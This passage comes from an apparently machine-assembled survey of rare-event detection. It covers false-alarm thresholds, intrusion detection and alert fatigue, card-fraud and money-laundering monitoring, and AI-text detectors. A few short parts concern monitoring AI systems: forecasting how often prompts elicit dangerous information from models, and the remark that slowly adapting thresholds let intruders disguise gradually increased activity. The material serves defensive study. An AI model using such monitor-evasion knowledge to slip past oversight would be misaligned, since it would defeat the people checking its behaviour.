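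*Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021) explains that setting u too high leaves too few excesses for a stable fit, while setting it too low includes ordinary scores that do not follow the tail's shape. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) fits the top 2 percent of scores and requires at least 30 excesses. Its target false-alarm rate is 1 percent, which requires little extrapolation. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) notes that tail fitting could in principle reach false-alarm rates below 1/n, where n is the number of benign scores, but tests it only at 1 and 0.1 percent.

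Forecasts of harmful outputs provide evidence on longer extrapolation. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each of 100 to 1,000 prompts was to make a model reveal dangerous information. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and used it to predict the probability for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72 percent of the time. Using the tail was clearly better, but an error of up to tenfold would be large for a false-alarm rate, and relying on ten scores makes the result sensitive to which prompts are in the test.

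Even an exact threshold does nothing to improve detection, which is still only 0.015 percent in the Student's t example.

### Verifying a very low false-alarm rate

Testing a finished detector on fresh benign cases requires no assumption about the tail. If the true false-alarm rate is F, the chance of no alarms in n independent cases is (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for F gives approximately the 3/n limit used earlier, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 benign cases with no alarms, and showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

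A company should plan to test more than 30,000 cases, because a detector whose true rate is half the permitted 1 in 10,000 has only a 22 percent chance of raising no alarms in that many. With one alarm in n cases, the upper bound on the rate is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n, so the test would need roughly 47,000 or 63,000 cases.

The cases also have to be independent. If 30,000 sessions come from 300 developers, and each developer's sessions are all alike, the test provides little more information than 300 sessions would, so it could rule out only rates above about 1 percent.

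A low average can also hide a high rate in the tail. In a random sample of 30,000 sessions from the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, about 300 would be among the longest 1 percent. If the monitor flagged none of the 30,000, its overall flag rate would be below 0.01 percent, but its rate for the longest sessions could still be as high as 1 percent. To get the 0.01 percent guarantee for those sessions, a company would need 30,000 of them. It would have to collect extra long sessions deliberately or record about three million sessions in all.

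### When normal behavior changes

All these estimates depend on future cases coming from the same distribution as past ones. Johnston and colleagues estimate that 2.1 percent of a sample of individual Codex users sent at least one request in December 2025 that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, the figure was 25.6 percent. A rule that treated such requests as suspicious would have flagged about twelve times as large a share of users in May as in December, even with no increase in misconduct.

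The mix of tasks changes too. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai fell from 24 percent of traffic in November to 19 percent in February. The tail can also shrink. After the rise in Claude Code's longest turns described earlier, Anthropic saw them become somewhat shorter from mid-January, as the number of users doubled and people returned to work after the holidays. A threshold set in early January would then have been too lenient.

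False alarm rates are especially sensitive to small shifts when scores have light tails. Suppose a threshold is set to give 1 false alarm in 10,000, and all honest scores then rise by 0.5. The rate rises to more than 6 in 10,000 if the scores follow a bell curve, but by only about 7 percent if they follow Student's t. The flat tail of Student's t makes targets hard to detect. It also means that a small shift in honest behavior adds few false alarms, although a change in the tail itself can still add many.

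Some detectors update their thresholds continuously. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution* describes DSPOT, which subtracts a moving average of recent normal values before it fits the tail. The spacecraft system moves its threshold 5 percent of the way toward the newest estimate in each time window, and never changes it by more than 5 percent at once. This prevents sudden jumps, but if the correct threshold permanently doubled, the system would take 14 windows to cover half the distance. Faster updating would shorten the delay, but it would also let intruders pass off their activity as normal by increasing it gradually.

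Dar warns that old categories can give a misleading picture of new behavior. A company that changes its categories has to recalculate its Good–Turing estimate.

If the company knows how the mix of tasks will change, it can correct for that change. Li, Hays and colleagues weight each new failure by how common its task is in actual use relative to testing. A failure on a task that makes up 4 percent of use but only 1 percent of tests would count four times. Their guarantee requires these weights to be known and have an upper limit, so it does not cover a kind of task that appears only after testing ends.

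## Unusual versus malicious: network intrusion and payment fraud

Researchers have built anomaly detectors for network traffic for decades, but network operators have been slow to adopt them. When Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson published *Outside the Closed World* in 2010, many papers had reported good results from detectors that learn normal traffic and flag departures from it, yet most organizations still relied on signatures of known attacks. To explain this, Sommer and Paxson argued that finding attacks differs from the tasks where machine learning had already succeeded, such as recommending products or filtering spam.

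### Why organizations rarely used anomaly detectors

The "closed world" of the title is the assumption that anything unlike the examples of one class must belong to the other. A detector trained only on benign traffic relies on this assumption when it flags unfamiliar traffic as an attack. The assumption would be safe if the training data covered nearly all legitimate activity, but real networks keep producing new kinds of it.

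Mistakes in intrusion detection also have unusually serious consequences. A customer can ignore a bad book recommendation from an online shop, but a false alarm about an intrusion takes up an analyst's time, and a missed intrusion can damage a whole organization. When intrusions are as rare as in Axelsson's calculation, even a very small false-alarm rate can make a detector useless.

Network traffic is also hard to predict, because bandwidth, connection length and the mix of applications can all change greatly within seconds or hours. Totals over longer periods are steadier, but they can hide a short attack. Suppose a server sends about 1 gigabyte an hour, with a standard deviation of 0.8 gigabytes, and an intruder copies 0.5 gigabytes in one hour. The theft raises that hour's total by 0.6 standard deviations. If the hours vary independently, the daily total has a standard deviation of 3.9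 gigabytes, so the same theft raises it by only 0.13 standard deviations. Daily totals would work much better against an intruder who copied 0.5 gigabytes every hour, because that would raise the daily total by about three standard deviations.

Sommer and Paxson's best-known point is that an anomaly detector can show that activity is unusual without showing whether it is malicious, a problem they call the semantic gap. For example, a detector might report that a computer contacted 300 others in an hour when it usually contacts 20. The cause could be a worm, a new backup program or a technician looking for old printers. The analyst wants to know which, but the detector has no information about the cause. Whether the activity is acceptable can also depend on local rules, since a university may allow file sharing that a bank forbids.

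They advised designers to keep the scope narrow. A designer should start with one kind of attack, work out how it would differ from legitimate activity in the available data, and only then choose a method. After testing, the designer should examine the correct alarms as well as the false ones, because a detector can be right for a reason that will not hold on another network.

Outlier detection suits some attacks on websites. Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues (2022), in *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection*, describe how the monitoring tool Zeek can find these attacks by inspecting the text visitors send in web requests. A postal code field normally contains a few letters and digits. An attacker who wants to run commands on the site's database has to put unusual characters there, so an outlier in this field is a fairly clear sign of an attack.

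However, this detector has to read the content of the traffic, which encryption increasingly prevents. As Rimmer and colleagues explain, many detectors therefore use summaries of each connection, such as its duration and the number of bytes sent. These summaries protect privacy and take far less computing power. But they remove the text that helped the analyst interpret an outlier, again leaving only an unusual number.

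### Correct alarms about harmless events

Later studies of security operations centers (SOCs), the teams that monitor an organization's computers and networks, show that the semantic gap also affects signatures. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC staff and interviewed 21 in seven centers. The title comes from one analyst's estimate: "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". One survey respondent reported that 1 alert in 100 was a real threat, and another reported that 50 in 200 were.

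The interviewees distinguished false alarms, where no security event took place, from what one of them called benign triggers, where the detector correctly matches a pattern but the activity is legitimate. One customer of a monitoring company sold drop tables, probably a kind of folding side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes a table, and attackers use it. Every sale therefore set off an alarm for a database attack, but the analysts could not switch off the signature because a real attack might use the same words.

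In another case, analysts saw a large amount of an unfamiliar kind of traffic. The networking team, who sat next to them, knew nothing about it. The cause was a new security tool that someone had installed without telling the SOC. Nothing in the traffic would have explained this. A better model of normal traffic might have measured the change more precisely, but the analysts needed a record of who had installed what.

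This distinction helps explain why SOC staff in Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues' *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (2019) complained about the number of alerts but did not regard false positives as a major problem. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that analysts do not blame a tool for benign triggers because the tool worked as designed. A benign trigger still takes time to check, and it counts as a false alarm if the goal is to detect actual intrusions.

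Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, measured how common these cases are. They obtained 115 million network alerts, covering April 2018 to July 2022, from the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which monitors thousands of machines and more than 17,000 users. With two of the center's analysts, they sorted the alerts from 2020 onward, about 14.4 million, by cause.

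| Cause of alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attacks | 3.9 million | 27% |
| Authorized tests by outside security firms | 2.7 million | 19% |
| Logging failures | 2.6 million | 18% |
| Outside partners' websites on the center's machines | 1.4 million | 10% |
| Other benign triggers | 0.4 million | 3% |
| Unknown | 3.4 million | 24% |
| Related to three successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.008% |

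Benign triggers made up 49 percent of the alerts, but this total includes the logging failures, which have nothing to do with attacks. Without those and other purely informational messages, benign triggers would be about 37 percent of the rest. Both figures are low estimates because Yang and colleagues counted an alert as benign only when they had clear evidence. They could not explain almost a quarter of the alerts, even after much manual work.

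Nearly all the alerts related to successful attacks came from one incident. In November 2021, an intruder got into a server through a badly configured database and used the server to search for other victims. This produced 1,101 alerts, of which 1,069 came from repeated attempts to log in to other machines. When someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, only one of that day's 24,921 alerts was relevant.

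That one alert was enough for the SOC to find the miner because it came from a rule written to detect mining. The SOC had added the rule after an earlier incident in which an intruder mined cryptocurrency without triggering any network alerts. This supports Sommer and Paxson's advice, since an alert with a specific meaning can be useful even on a day with thousands of others. It also shows the approach's weakness, because the rule came too late for the first incident.

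The network monitor missed 4 of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. It worked best when an intruder scanned other machines or guessed passwords, and worst when someone took over an account and quietly stole a few documents or sent a few emails. The center's researchers work with colleagues abroad, so a login from another country is normal there. Account owners noticed two of the four missed attacks, and other people or tools found the rest.

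Anomaly detection may still help analysts decide which alerts to read first. Yang and colleagues gave each computer a daily score that was higher if the computer had triggered rare types of alert or many different types. All three attacks they could test had unusually high scores, though three cases are far too few to estimate a detection rate. The method avoids part of the semantic gap because it looks for outliers among alerts that already have a described cause, so an analyst who opens a high-scoring case has some idea what to investigate.

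### What too many alerts do to analysts

The supercomputing center's SOC has nine members. Automatic rules deal with about 45 percent of alerts by blocking their source without human help, but some 13,000 a day may still need attention. At 21 seconds each, the average time in the login experiment described earlier, checking them all would take 76 hours of work a day, or more than eight hours for each team member. The center's investigations after successful attacks took much longer, 53 days on average.

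Alert fatigue is the loss of attention and trust that can follow when most alarms reveal no real threat. The standard example is the theft of card data from the US retailer Target in 2013. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, a newly installed tool detected the attackers' software, and a security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the software automatically, but Target's staff had turned that function off. Many security operations centers (SOCs) do the same because they expect false alarms and do not want them to interrupt the business.

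Alahmadi and colleagues also found pressures that increase the number of alarms. Analysts at security operations centers that monitor other companies' networks worry about looking incompetent or incurring fines if they miss something, so they pass on many doubtful alarms. This leaves their customers with more to check.

There is fairly good evidence that analysts find the workload exhausting, but weaker evidence on how many attacks they miss because of it. Target is a single case, and one alarm looks more important in hindsight than it did among many others. The interviews relied on managers to recruit their own staff. Of the 227 successful attacks recorded at the supercomputing center over 20 years, staff discovered 66 percent on the day they happened, so a large number of alerts does not always prevent a quick response.

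Even when analysts judge alerts correctly, their decisions can mislead a detector trained on them. An analyst may label an alert "harmless" after identifying its cause, or only because similar alerts had usually been harmless. In the second case, the detector learns the analysts' habits and may ignore an attack that resembles a common false alarm.

### Why detectors did better in the laboratory

Sommer and Paxson had warned about misleading evaluations, and a later review found that they were still common. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten kinds of mistake. Every paper had at least three. In 90 percent, the data did not fully represent the problem, and in 73 percent, the researchers trained on information that would not have been available in practice. More than half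 tested only under laboratory conditions.

Arp and colleagues retested an intrusion detector called Kitsune to see how much such mistakes matter. Kitsune calculates 115 features for each packet and feeds them to a group of neural networks trained to reproduce normal traffic. If the networks reproduce a packet badly, Kitsune treats it as an anomaly. The test data came from three computers and nine smart devices, and included a Mirai malware infection.

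Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune with a rule that only counts packets. The rule finds the range containing the middle half of the packet counts in normal traffic, and raises an alarm if a 10-second count falls outside that range by more than 1.5 times its width. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the rule detected 99.6 percent of the malicious packets and Kitsune detected 88.2 percent. The simple rule did better because the infection was very obvious, with the number of packets changing sharply when it began and all benign activity seeming to stop at the same moment.

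The experiment shows that researchers cannot use this recording to judge whether a complex detector is worth having. Counting packets might not find Mirai on a real network, where the infection could be a tiny part of the traffic. The twelve devices also produce only a small range of legitimate behavior, so a detector could do very well on them and still fail on a network with thousands of users.

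Another test concerned malicious Android apps. Researchers often collect benign apps from Google's official store and malicious ones from many sources, including Chinese app stores. With apps collected this way, one classifier detected 96 percent of the malicious apps and another detected 88 percent. When both kinds of app came from Google's store, they detected only 85 and 73 percent. The address "play.google.com" had been one of the five strongest signs of a benign app in the earlier data. The classifiers had partly learned to identify an app's source, which helped only because the benign and malicious apps had been collected from different places.

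Yang and colleagues point out that most public datasets label traffic only as "benign" or "attack", but 76 percent of the alerts they sorted were benign triggers or failed attacks. Labelling these as attacks would train a detector to produce more of the alerts that analysts already ignore, while labelling them as benign would train it to accept patterns that real attackers use. They recommend separate labels for successful attacks, failed attacks and benign triggers, and tests in which as few as 1 case in 10,000 is a real target.

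### Where deployment stands in 2025 and 2026

SANS (2026), a company that trains security staff, surveyed 444 people and found that 79 percent of security operations centers (SOCs) use AI or machine-learning tools. But only 36 percent have made these tools part of a defined workflow, according to Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), a sponsor's summary of the results. In other SOCs, analysts may consult an AI tool only when they choose to. The figures cover all kinds of AI, so they do not measure how many SOCs depend on an anomaly detector to find attacks.

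Some organizations do use anomaly detection. The US Department of Homeland Security's list of AI projects (DHS, 2024) included network anomaly detection for the security operations center at its cybersecurity agency. This entry combined two earlier ones, one of which covered models that produce alerts from combined security records. The detector therefore works within a larger system in which people can compare its output with other evidence.

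Machine learning is often used for a different task from the one Sommer and Paxson discussed. Many SOCs use rules to produce alerts and can then use machine learning to classify, rank or group them. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) repeats an earlier criticism of these "end of pipe" solutions, which deal with excess alerts only after the rules have produced them. It recommends writing more specific rules instead. This is close to Sommer and Paxson's advice to keep the scope narrow, although it applies to signatures.

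*Operationalizing Cyber Attack Prediction* (2026) finds that a critical gap remains between research results and practical use, and attributes it partly to outdated datasets, narrow coverage of attacks and results that are hard to interpret in real time. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) reports that the challenges in security operations stayed largely the same over nine years of surveys. In its announcement of the 2026 results, SANS says that practitioners complain of too many unconnected alerts and too little shared context. Among security leaders, 24 percent named the lack of an organization-wide view as their biggest obstacle, ahead of staff shortages.

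### How a bank scores a card payment

Card fraud is also rare, but banks have used automatic scoring successfully for years. A research group at the Université Libre de Bruxelles and the payment company Worldline published a dataset of real European card payments from two days in September 2013. It contains 492 frauds among 284,807 payments, a base rate of 0.17 percent.

A card payment is easier to describe than network traffic because every record has the same few fields, such as the amount, the time, the shop and the card number. The bank can calculate further features from earlier records. For the €600 camera described earlier, these might include the customer's average payment over the past month, the number of payments on the card in the past day, and the share of recent payments at that shop that customers later disputed.

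A bank can build a profile of a customer from features such as their average payment. A €600 camera costs 15 times the average for someone who usually spends €40 at a time, but it might cost only slightly more than usual for a photographer who often buys equipment. A new customer has no history, so the bank can use the average for a peer group, such as people of a similar age who hold the same type of card. A poorly chosen group can make ordinary payments look suspicious.

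The steps so far resemble anomaly detection, but the next one uses examples of fraud. In one experiment, *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* trains a random forest, a set of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to the payment, such as whether the amount is more than ten times the customer's average and whether the shop is abroad. Training selects the tests that best separate fraud from genuine purchases in past payments. If 350 of 500 trees classify the camera purchase as fraud, its score is 0.7.

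The score therefore measures similarity to past frauds, and a payment can be very unusual without scoring high. Buying a car is rare for any customer, but if past car purchases were nearly all genuine, the trees learn to give them low scores. A €1 online payment is ordinary, but thieves often make one to check that a stolen card works. If the next payment is for a €500 gift card, the trees can learn to give the combination a high score. With enough labelled frauds, the bank can approximate the likelihood ratio without having to assume that fraud is rare under a model of normal spending.

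The layers of checks described earlier apply different standards. As *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) explains, checks that can refuse a payment on the spot favor precision, because refusing a genuine payment annoys the customer. Checks on completed payments can use more information about the card's history.

An alert may wait from a few minutes to several days for an investigator. The paper proposes using any further payments on the card during this time to update the score. The camera purchase looks much more suspicious if three more follow in different cities, and less so if the customer then buys the usual groceries at the usual shop. This evidence takes no extra effort to collect, but a thief can keep spending while the bank waits, so the paper recommends the method as an addition to ordinary detection.

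### A fixed number of checks each day

The Brussels data contain about 142,000 payments a day, of which 246 are frauds. The detector that catches 80 percent of frauds and wrongly flags 2 percent of legitimate payments would raise about 3,040 alerts a day, of which 6.5 percent would be actual frauds. If investigators can check only 100 payments a day, the bank has to choose the 100 with the highest scores.

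Suppose that 60 of the 100 flagged payments are frauds. Precision is then 60 percent, although the bank's investigators catch only 24 percent of all frauds. The false-alarm rate is 40 in 142,158 genuine payments, or 0.03 percent. An alert is therefore about 870 times as likely for a fraud as for a genuine payment. The ratio can be this high because the detector has to recognize only the most obvious quarter of frauds. Other defenses, including automatic refusals and customer complaints, can deal with some of the rest.

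For this reason, researchers often judge fraud detectors by their precision on the top 100 alerts, or some other fixed number. Unlike the AUROC, this measures how many of the alerts investigators review are actually fraud. But it doesn't count frauds further down the list, so a detector that finds the same simple type of fraud every day could have excellent precision and miss every other type.

Checking cards instead of individual payments makes better use of investigators' time. If a thief has used one card five times, a single call to the cardholder can settle all five payments, and blocking the card prevents a sixth. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies* tests detection of fraudulent cards as well as fraudulent payments.

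### How a bank learns which payments were fraudulent

Investigators label payments quickly, but only the ones they check. Most other labels come from customers. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) describes the chargeback, in which a bank returns money to a cardholder who has disputed a payment. The cardholder first has to notice the payment and report it, which can take days or weeks. Until then, the bank's records do not distinguish the fraud from a genuine purchase.

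People don't normally report that a payment was genuine. According to *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024), a bank usually treats a payment as genuine once a fixed period has passed without a complaint. When customers or investigators notice fraud quickly, the payment is therefore labeled as fraud long before other payments made on the same day are labeled as genuine.

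Delays in reporting fraud can mislead a bank about recent trends. Suppose customers have reported only 40 percent of last week's frauds so far. The records then show a fraud rate of 0.07 percent when the true rate is 0.17 percent. Using these records as if they were complete would also train the detector to treat the unreported frauds as genuine payments. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* uses such partly complete records to forecast conditions in the next period, which is safer than assuming they are complete.

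Waiting for complete labels also has a drawback, because thieves change their methods. If a new kind of fraud lasts three weeks and complete labels take a month, the detector can't train on those labels until the fraud has ended. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies* therefore combines two classifiers, one trained on older payments with complete labels and the other on payments that investigators have recently checked. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how much each contributes to the score. If the bank trained a single classifier on both sets, its investigators' 100 daily results would make up less than 0.1 percent of the data and have little influence.

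The recent labels are also a biased sample, since investigators check only payments that look suspicious. If a new kind of fraud gets low scores, nobody checks it, and the second classifier never learns about it. A bank could set aside a few checks for randomly chosen payments, but with a base rate of 0.17 percent, five random checks a day would find one fraud about every four months. The bank would do better to check payments whose scores are uncertain or that differ from anything in the training data.

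Customers fill much of this gap because they can see every payment on their own cards and so, between them, can check all 142,000 payments a day. The resulting labels are imperfect. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that some customers rarely read their statements, so some frauds stay labelled as genuine. Others dispute purchases they made, either because they don't recognize the shop's name or because they want their money back. But the labels cover the whole range of payments and do not depend on the detector's choices.

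### Money laundering: similar data, few answers

Banks also monitor payments for money laundering, which means hiding the criminal origin of money. The records are much like those used to detect card fraud, and the detectors look for known patterns. In the United States, for example, banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so a series of deposits just below that amount can trigger an alert. But a restaurant that takes in $9,500 in cash every weekend produces the same pattern.

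An analyst reviews the alert and either closes it or sends a report to a government agency that collects financial intelligence. Most alerts lead to no further action. When the analyst sends a report, the bank often never learns whether the suspicion was correct. The agency may combine the report with others, the police may not investigate, and any conviction may come years later.

There is also no one in the cardholder's position to dispute a payment. The sender and receiver may both be part of the scheme, and the victims of the original crime usually have no connection to the account. If the bank never raises an alert, it may have no other way to learn what it missed. The bank therefore has almost no way to measure its detection rate, whereas a card issuer can at least count disputes about payments that its detector passed.

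Banks can train a detector on their analysts' decisions, but those decisions show which transfers analysts found suspicious, not which ones involved laundering. Suppose analysts usually report large transfers to a certain country because their training materials mention it. The detector will learn to score these transfers highly, analysts will see more of them, and the bank will send more reports. The detector's precision, measured against analysts' decisions, may rise even if none of the additional transfers involves a crime.

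The penalties also encourage caution, because regulators can fine a bank heavily for failing to report suspicious activity, while an unnecessary report mainly burdens the customer and the agency that receives it. Contracted security analysts have a similar incentive to pass doubtful alarms on to their clients. A bank may therefore have good reasons to keep a detector with very low precision, and the number of alerts it produces is a poor measure of how much laundering takes place.

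### Conditions that make a low base rate manageable

Structured data let a bank describe every payment in the same way, but they cannot be enough to detect fraud, because money-laundering detectors also have them. It also helps that thieves reuse stolen card numbers, shops and methods, so recent frauds provide information about new ones. The Brussels data cover two days and contain more than twice as many confirmed frauds as the total number of successful attacks that the supercomputing center recorded in 20 years. A detector trained on the center's attacks would have few examples of each type, many involving software that nobody uses any more.

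Comparing card fraud with money laundering suggests that feedback is the most important condition for effective detection. A card issuer learns about much of the fraud it missed within weeks and can correct both the detector and the threshold. This feedback has to come from outside the detector, as a cardholder's complaint does. Without it, a bank can measure how often analysts agree with its alerts, but not how much crime it misses.

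Banks can tolerate the remaining errors in fraud detection because the losses are limited. If a fraud costs €600 and an investigator's check costs €6, then by the cost rule given earlier, a check is worthwhile whenever the chance of fraud is above about 1 percent. The bank can estimate both amounts from thousands of past cases, refund the customers it failed to protect and treat the losses as a business expense. The average harm from an intrusion is much harder to estimate, because an intrusion might do no damage or might close a hospital, and a few missed cases can outweigh years of good results.

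These conditions depend on the task more than on the industry. If a criminal persuades a customer to send a large transfer, the payment comes from the customer's own phone with the correct password, and the loss may be their life savings. Two of the advantages of card-fraud detection are much weaker here, even though the data and the bank are the same. In network security, detecting password guessing and mass scanning has some of the same advantages as detecting card fraud. These attacks happen constantly, follow simple patterns and leave clear records, and a mistaken block usually cuts off only one address for a while. The supercomputing center lets automatic rules handle many such alerts, but it still needs people to find the intruder who logs in with a stolen password and copies a few files.

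## Machine-generated text and images against the range of human work

Cardholders complain about fraudulent charges, but students rarely confess that a chatbot wrote their essays, and many of a detector's mistakes never come to light. Text detection does have an advantage over fraud detection. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so researchers can run a detector on older writing and treat almost every alarm as false.

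Machine-written text can also be far more common than fraud. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to a US master's program that bans AI writing. In 2025, 56 percent of applicants submitted at least one essay that the commercial detector GPTZero classed with high confidence as mainly AI-written. Good precision is much easier to achieve at base rates this high than in fraud detection.

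### How text detectors work

The oldest approach measures how predictable a text is. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, and chatbots mostly choose words with high probabilities. A detector can therefore run a suspect text through a language model and calculate its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to word i, and n is the number of words. If every word has a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8. If half the words have a probability of 1/2 and the rest 1/32, the perplexity is also 8, but the text mixes predictable words with surprising ones. Some detectors treat this variation, called burstiness, as a sign of a human author. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, GPTZero relies on both perplexity and burstiness.

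Low perplexity means that a model could easily have written the text, so m(x) is high, but the likelihood ratio may not be, because a person might have been just as likely to write it. Rental contracts and weather reports, for example, are predictable whoever writes them. Newer methods try to correct for this. Binoculars uses two related language models and compares the text's perplexity with how improbable one model's predictions are under the other. This partly adjusts for subjects where any text would be predictable. DetectGPT checks whether small changes in wording make the text less probable, as they tend to do with machine text.

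A trained classifier learns from labelled human and machine texts, so in effect it estimates the likelihood ratio. The estimate is reliable only for writing that resembles the training data. The commercial detector Pangram works this way, and its developers repeatedly expand its training data with difficult examples close to the boundary between the two classes.

Other detectors use a language model to rewrite the text and then compare the two versions. Machine text tends to stay statistically similar when rewritten, because similar models produced both versions, while human text usually shifts toward the model's style.

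### Why predictable writers are at risk

People who write in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary, simpler sentences and more repetition, which make their text easier to predict. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that detectors flagged most of the essays they tested from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. According to Fortune (2023), the writer Janelle Shane pointed out that a student who used a chatbot to write or reword an essay was, perversely, less likely to set off a detector than one who had never used AI.

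Comparing two groups of writers does not show whether language caused the difference, because the groups may also write about different subjects. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing two versions of the same document. An editing company supplied 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers, along with its human editors' corrected versions. The table shows how often five of the 13 public detectors tested flagged manuscripts from 2018 to 2022.

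| Detector | Method | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | Predictability | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Predictability compared with that of alternative wordings | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Binoculars | Comparison of two models | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The same editing raised the false-alarm rate of Fast-DetectGPT and lowered that of MAGE. Scores generally changed more with heavier editing, so these detectors respond partly to style, even when the author and content stay the same. Park and colleagues used each detector's public settings, and a false-alarm rate near 100 percent probably means that the threshold does not suit academic writing.

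A false-alarm rate of zero does not make Binoculars a good detector, because the test did not measure how much machine-written text it missed. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) tested Binoculars and three other public detectors on scientific abstracts that language models had rewritten. With thresholds that allowed 1 percent false alarms, all four missed more than two thirds of the rewrites from every model version.

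Commercial detectors now seem to treat non-native writers more fairly. Isley and colleagues found almost no flagged essays in the three admissions cycles before applicants could have made much use of ChatGPT, and no sign of a higher false-alarm rate for international applicants or people who had taken an English test. These applicants had to write well enough for graduate school, so the result may not hold for beginners. Still, it suggests that the bias found in 2023 came from particular detectors and that others can avoid it.

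Other groups may face similar problems. Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026) report in *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems* that detectors wrongly flagged a considerable amount of human text from the social web, and flagged liberal political discourse more often than conservative. Detectors could also wrongly flag the work of professional writers, because language models learned from polished prose.

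The Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* describes a small test of this risk. The Guild, a US writers' organization, ran ten of its own articles from 2022 or earlier through five detectors. Pangram, Originality.ai and Grammarly gave every article an AI score of 9 percent or less. ZeroGPT's scores ranged from 5 to 76 percent and Sidekicker.ai's from 71 to 100 percent. Ten articles are enough to expose a very inaccurate detector, but one that passes all ten could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 26 percent.

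### One detector, several kinds of writing

A detector's error rates can change drastically on a kind of writing it was not trained on. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (Morloher, Reschke and Mady, 2026) tested this with 1,199 human news articles and 3,597 articles that three open language models wrote from the same headlines, all cut to about 150 words. Two of the detectors were trained on human and ChatGPT answers to questions, and another was trained on a broader mix of web text. All the detectors used a threshold of 0.5.

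| Detector | Training data | Test texts | Human texts flagged | Machine texts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Answers to questions | News | 0.08% | 46% | 0.90 |
| RoBERTa | Answers to questions | News | 43% | 99.7% | 0.81 |
| RoBERTa | Broad mix | News | 0.08% | 48% | 0.995 |
| RoBERTa | Broad mix | Wikipedia | 17% | 87% | 0.91 |

If a tenth of the news articles were machine-written, DistilBERT's precision would be 98 percent, while that of RoBERTa, trained on the same data, would be 20 percent.

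The AUROCs show that these errors have different causes. The broadly trained RoBERTa ranked nearly all the news articles correctly, but its threshold was too high. A lower one would have caught far more machine text with few extra false alarms. The RoBERTa trained on answers ranked the articles much less accurately, so a higher threshold would have reduced its false alarms but missed many more machine texts. Finding the right threshold for a new kind of writing usually takes labelled examples of it, which a school or newspaper may not have.

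The machine articles were also unusual in ways that may have made them easier to detect. The prompt specified reports for a neighborhood app, while the human articles covered national news. Words such as "interested" and "questions" were among the strongest signs of AI, because the models often invited readers to get in touch. But invented names of people and courthouses helped some machine articles pass as human.

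On Wikipedia introductions, the broadly trained RoBERTa had a false-alarm rate about 200 times as high as on news. Morloher and colleagues suggest that it associates formal, factual prose with machines. That can't be the whole explanation, because detectors differ in which formal prose they flag. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) compares two detectors trained on the same set of answers, with fixed thresholds. RoBERTa correctly classified all the human scientific texts as human, but only 48 percent of the human Wikipedia texts. BERT, an older model, correctly classified 90 percent of the Wikipedia texts but only 59 percent of the scientific ones.

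Detectors may partly be learning to recognize where a text came from. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on two benchmark collections, one with human texts largely from fiction and the other with human texts from sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit. The most important features differed markedly between the collections, and detectors that did well on one kind of text did much worse on others. The malware classifiers described earlier had a similar flaw, because they learned to recognize an app store.

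### The case for the best commercial detectors

The best commercial detectors now raise very few false alarms across many kinds of writing. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three of them on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, résumés and reviews, and on matching sets written by each of four language models. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.1 percent and GPTZero 0.7 percent, while an older open detector flagged 95 percent of them. Pangram and GPTZero missed at most 3 percent of any model's passages, and Originality.ai missed between 3 and 37 percent.

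Jabarian and Imas also suggest a way to choose between detectors. A university first decides what false-alarm rate it can accept, such as 0.5 percent. It then sets each detector's threshold to stay within that limit and compares how much machine text each one catches. Pangram was the only detector that met a limit this strict without losing accuracy.

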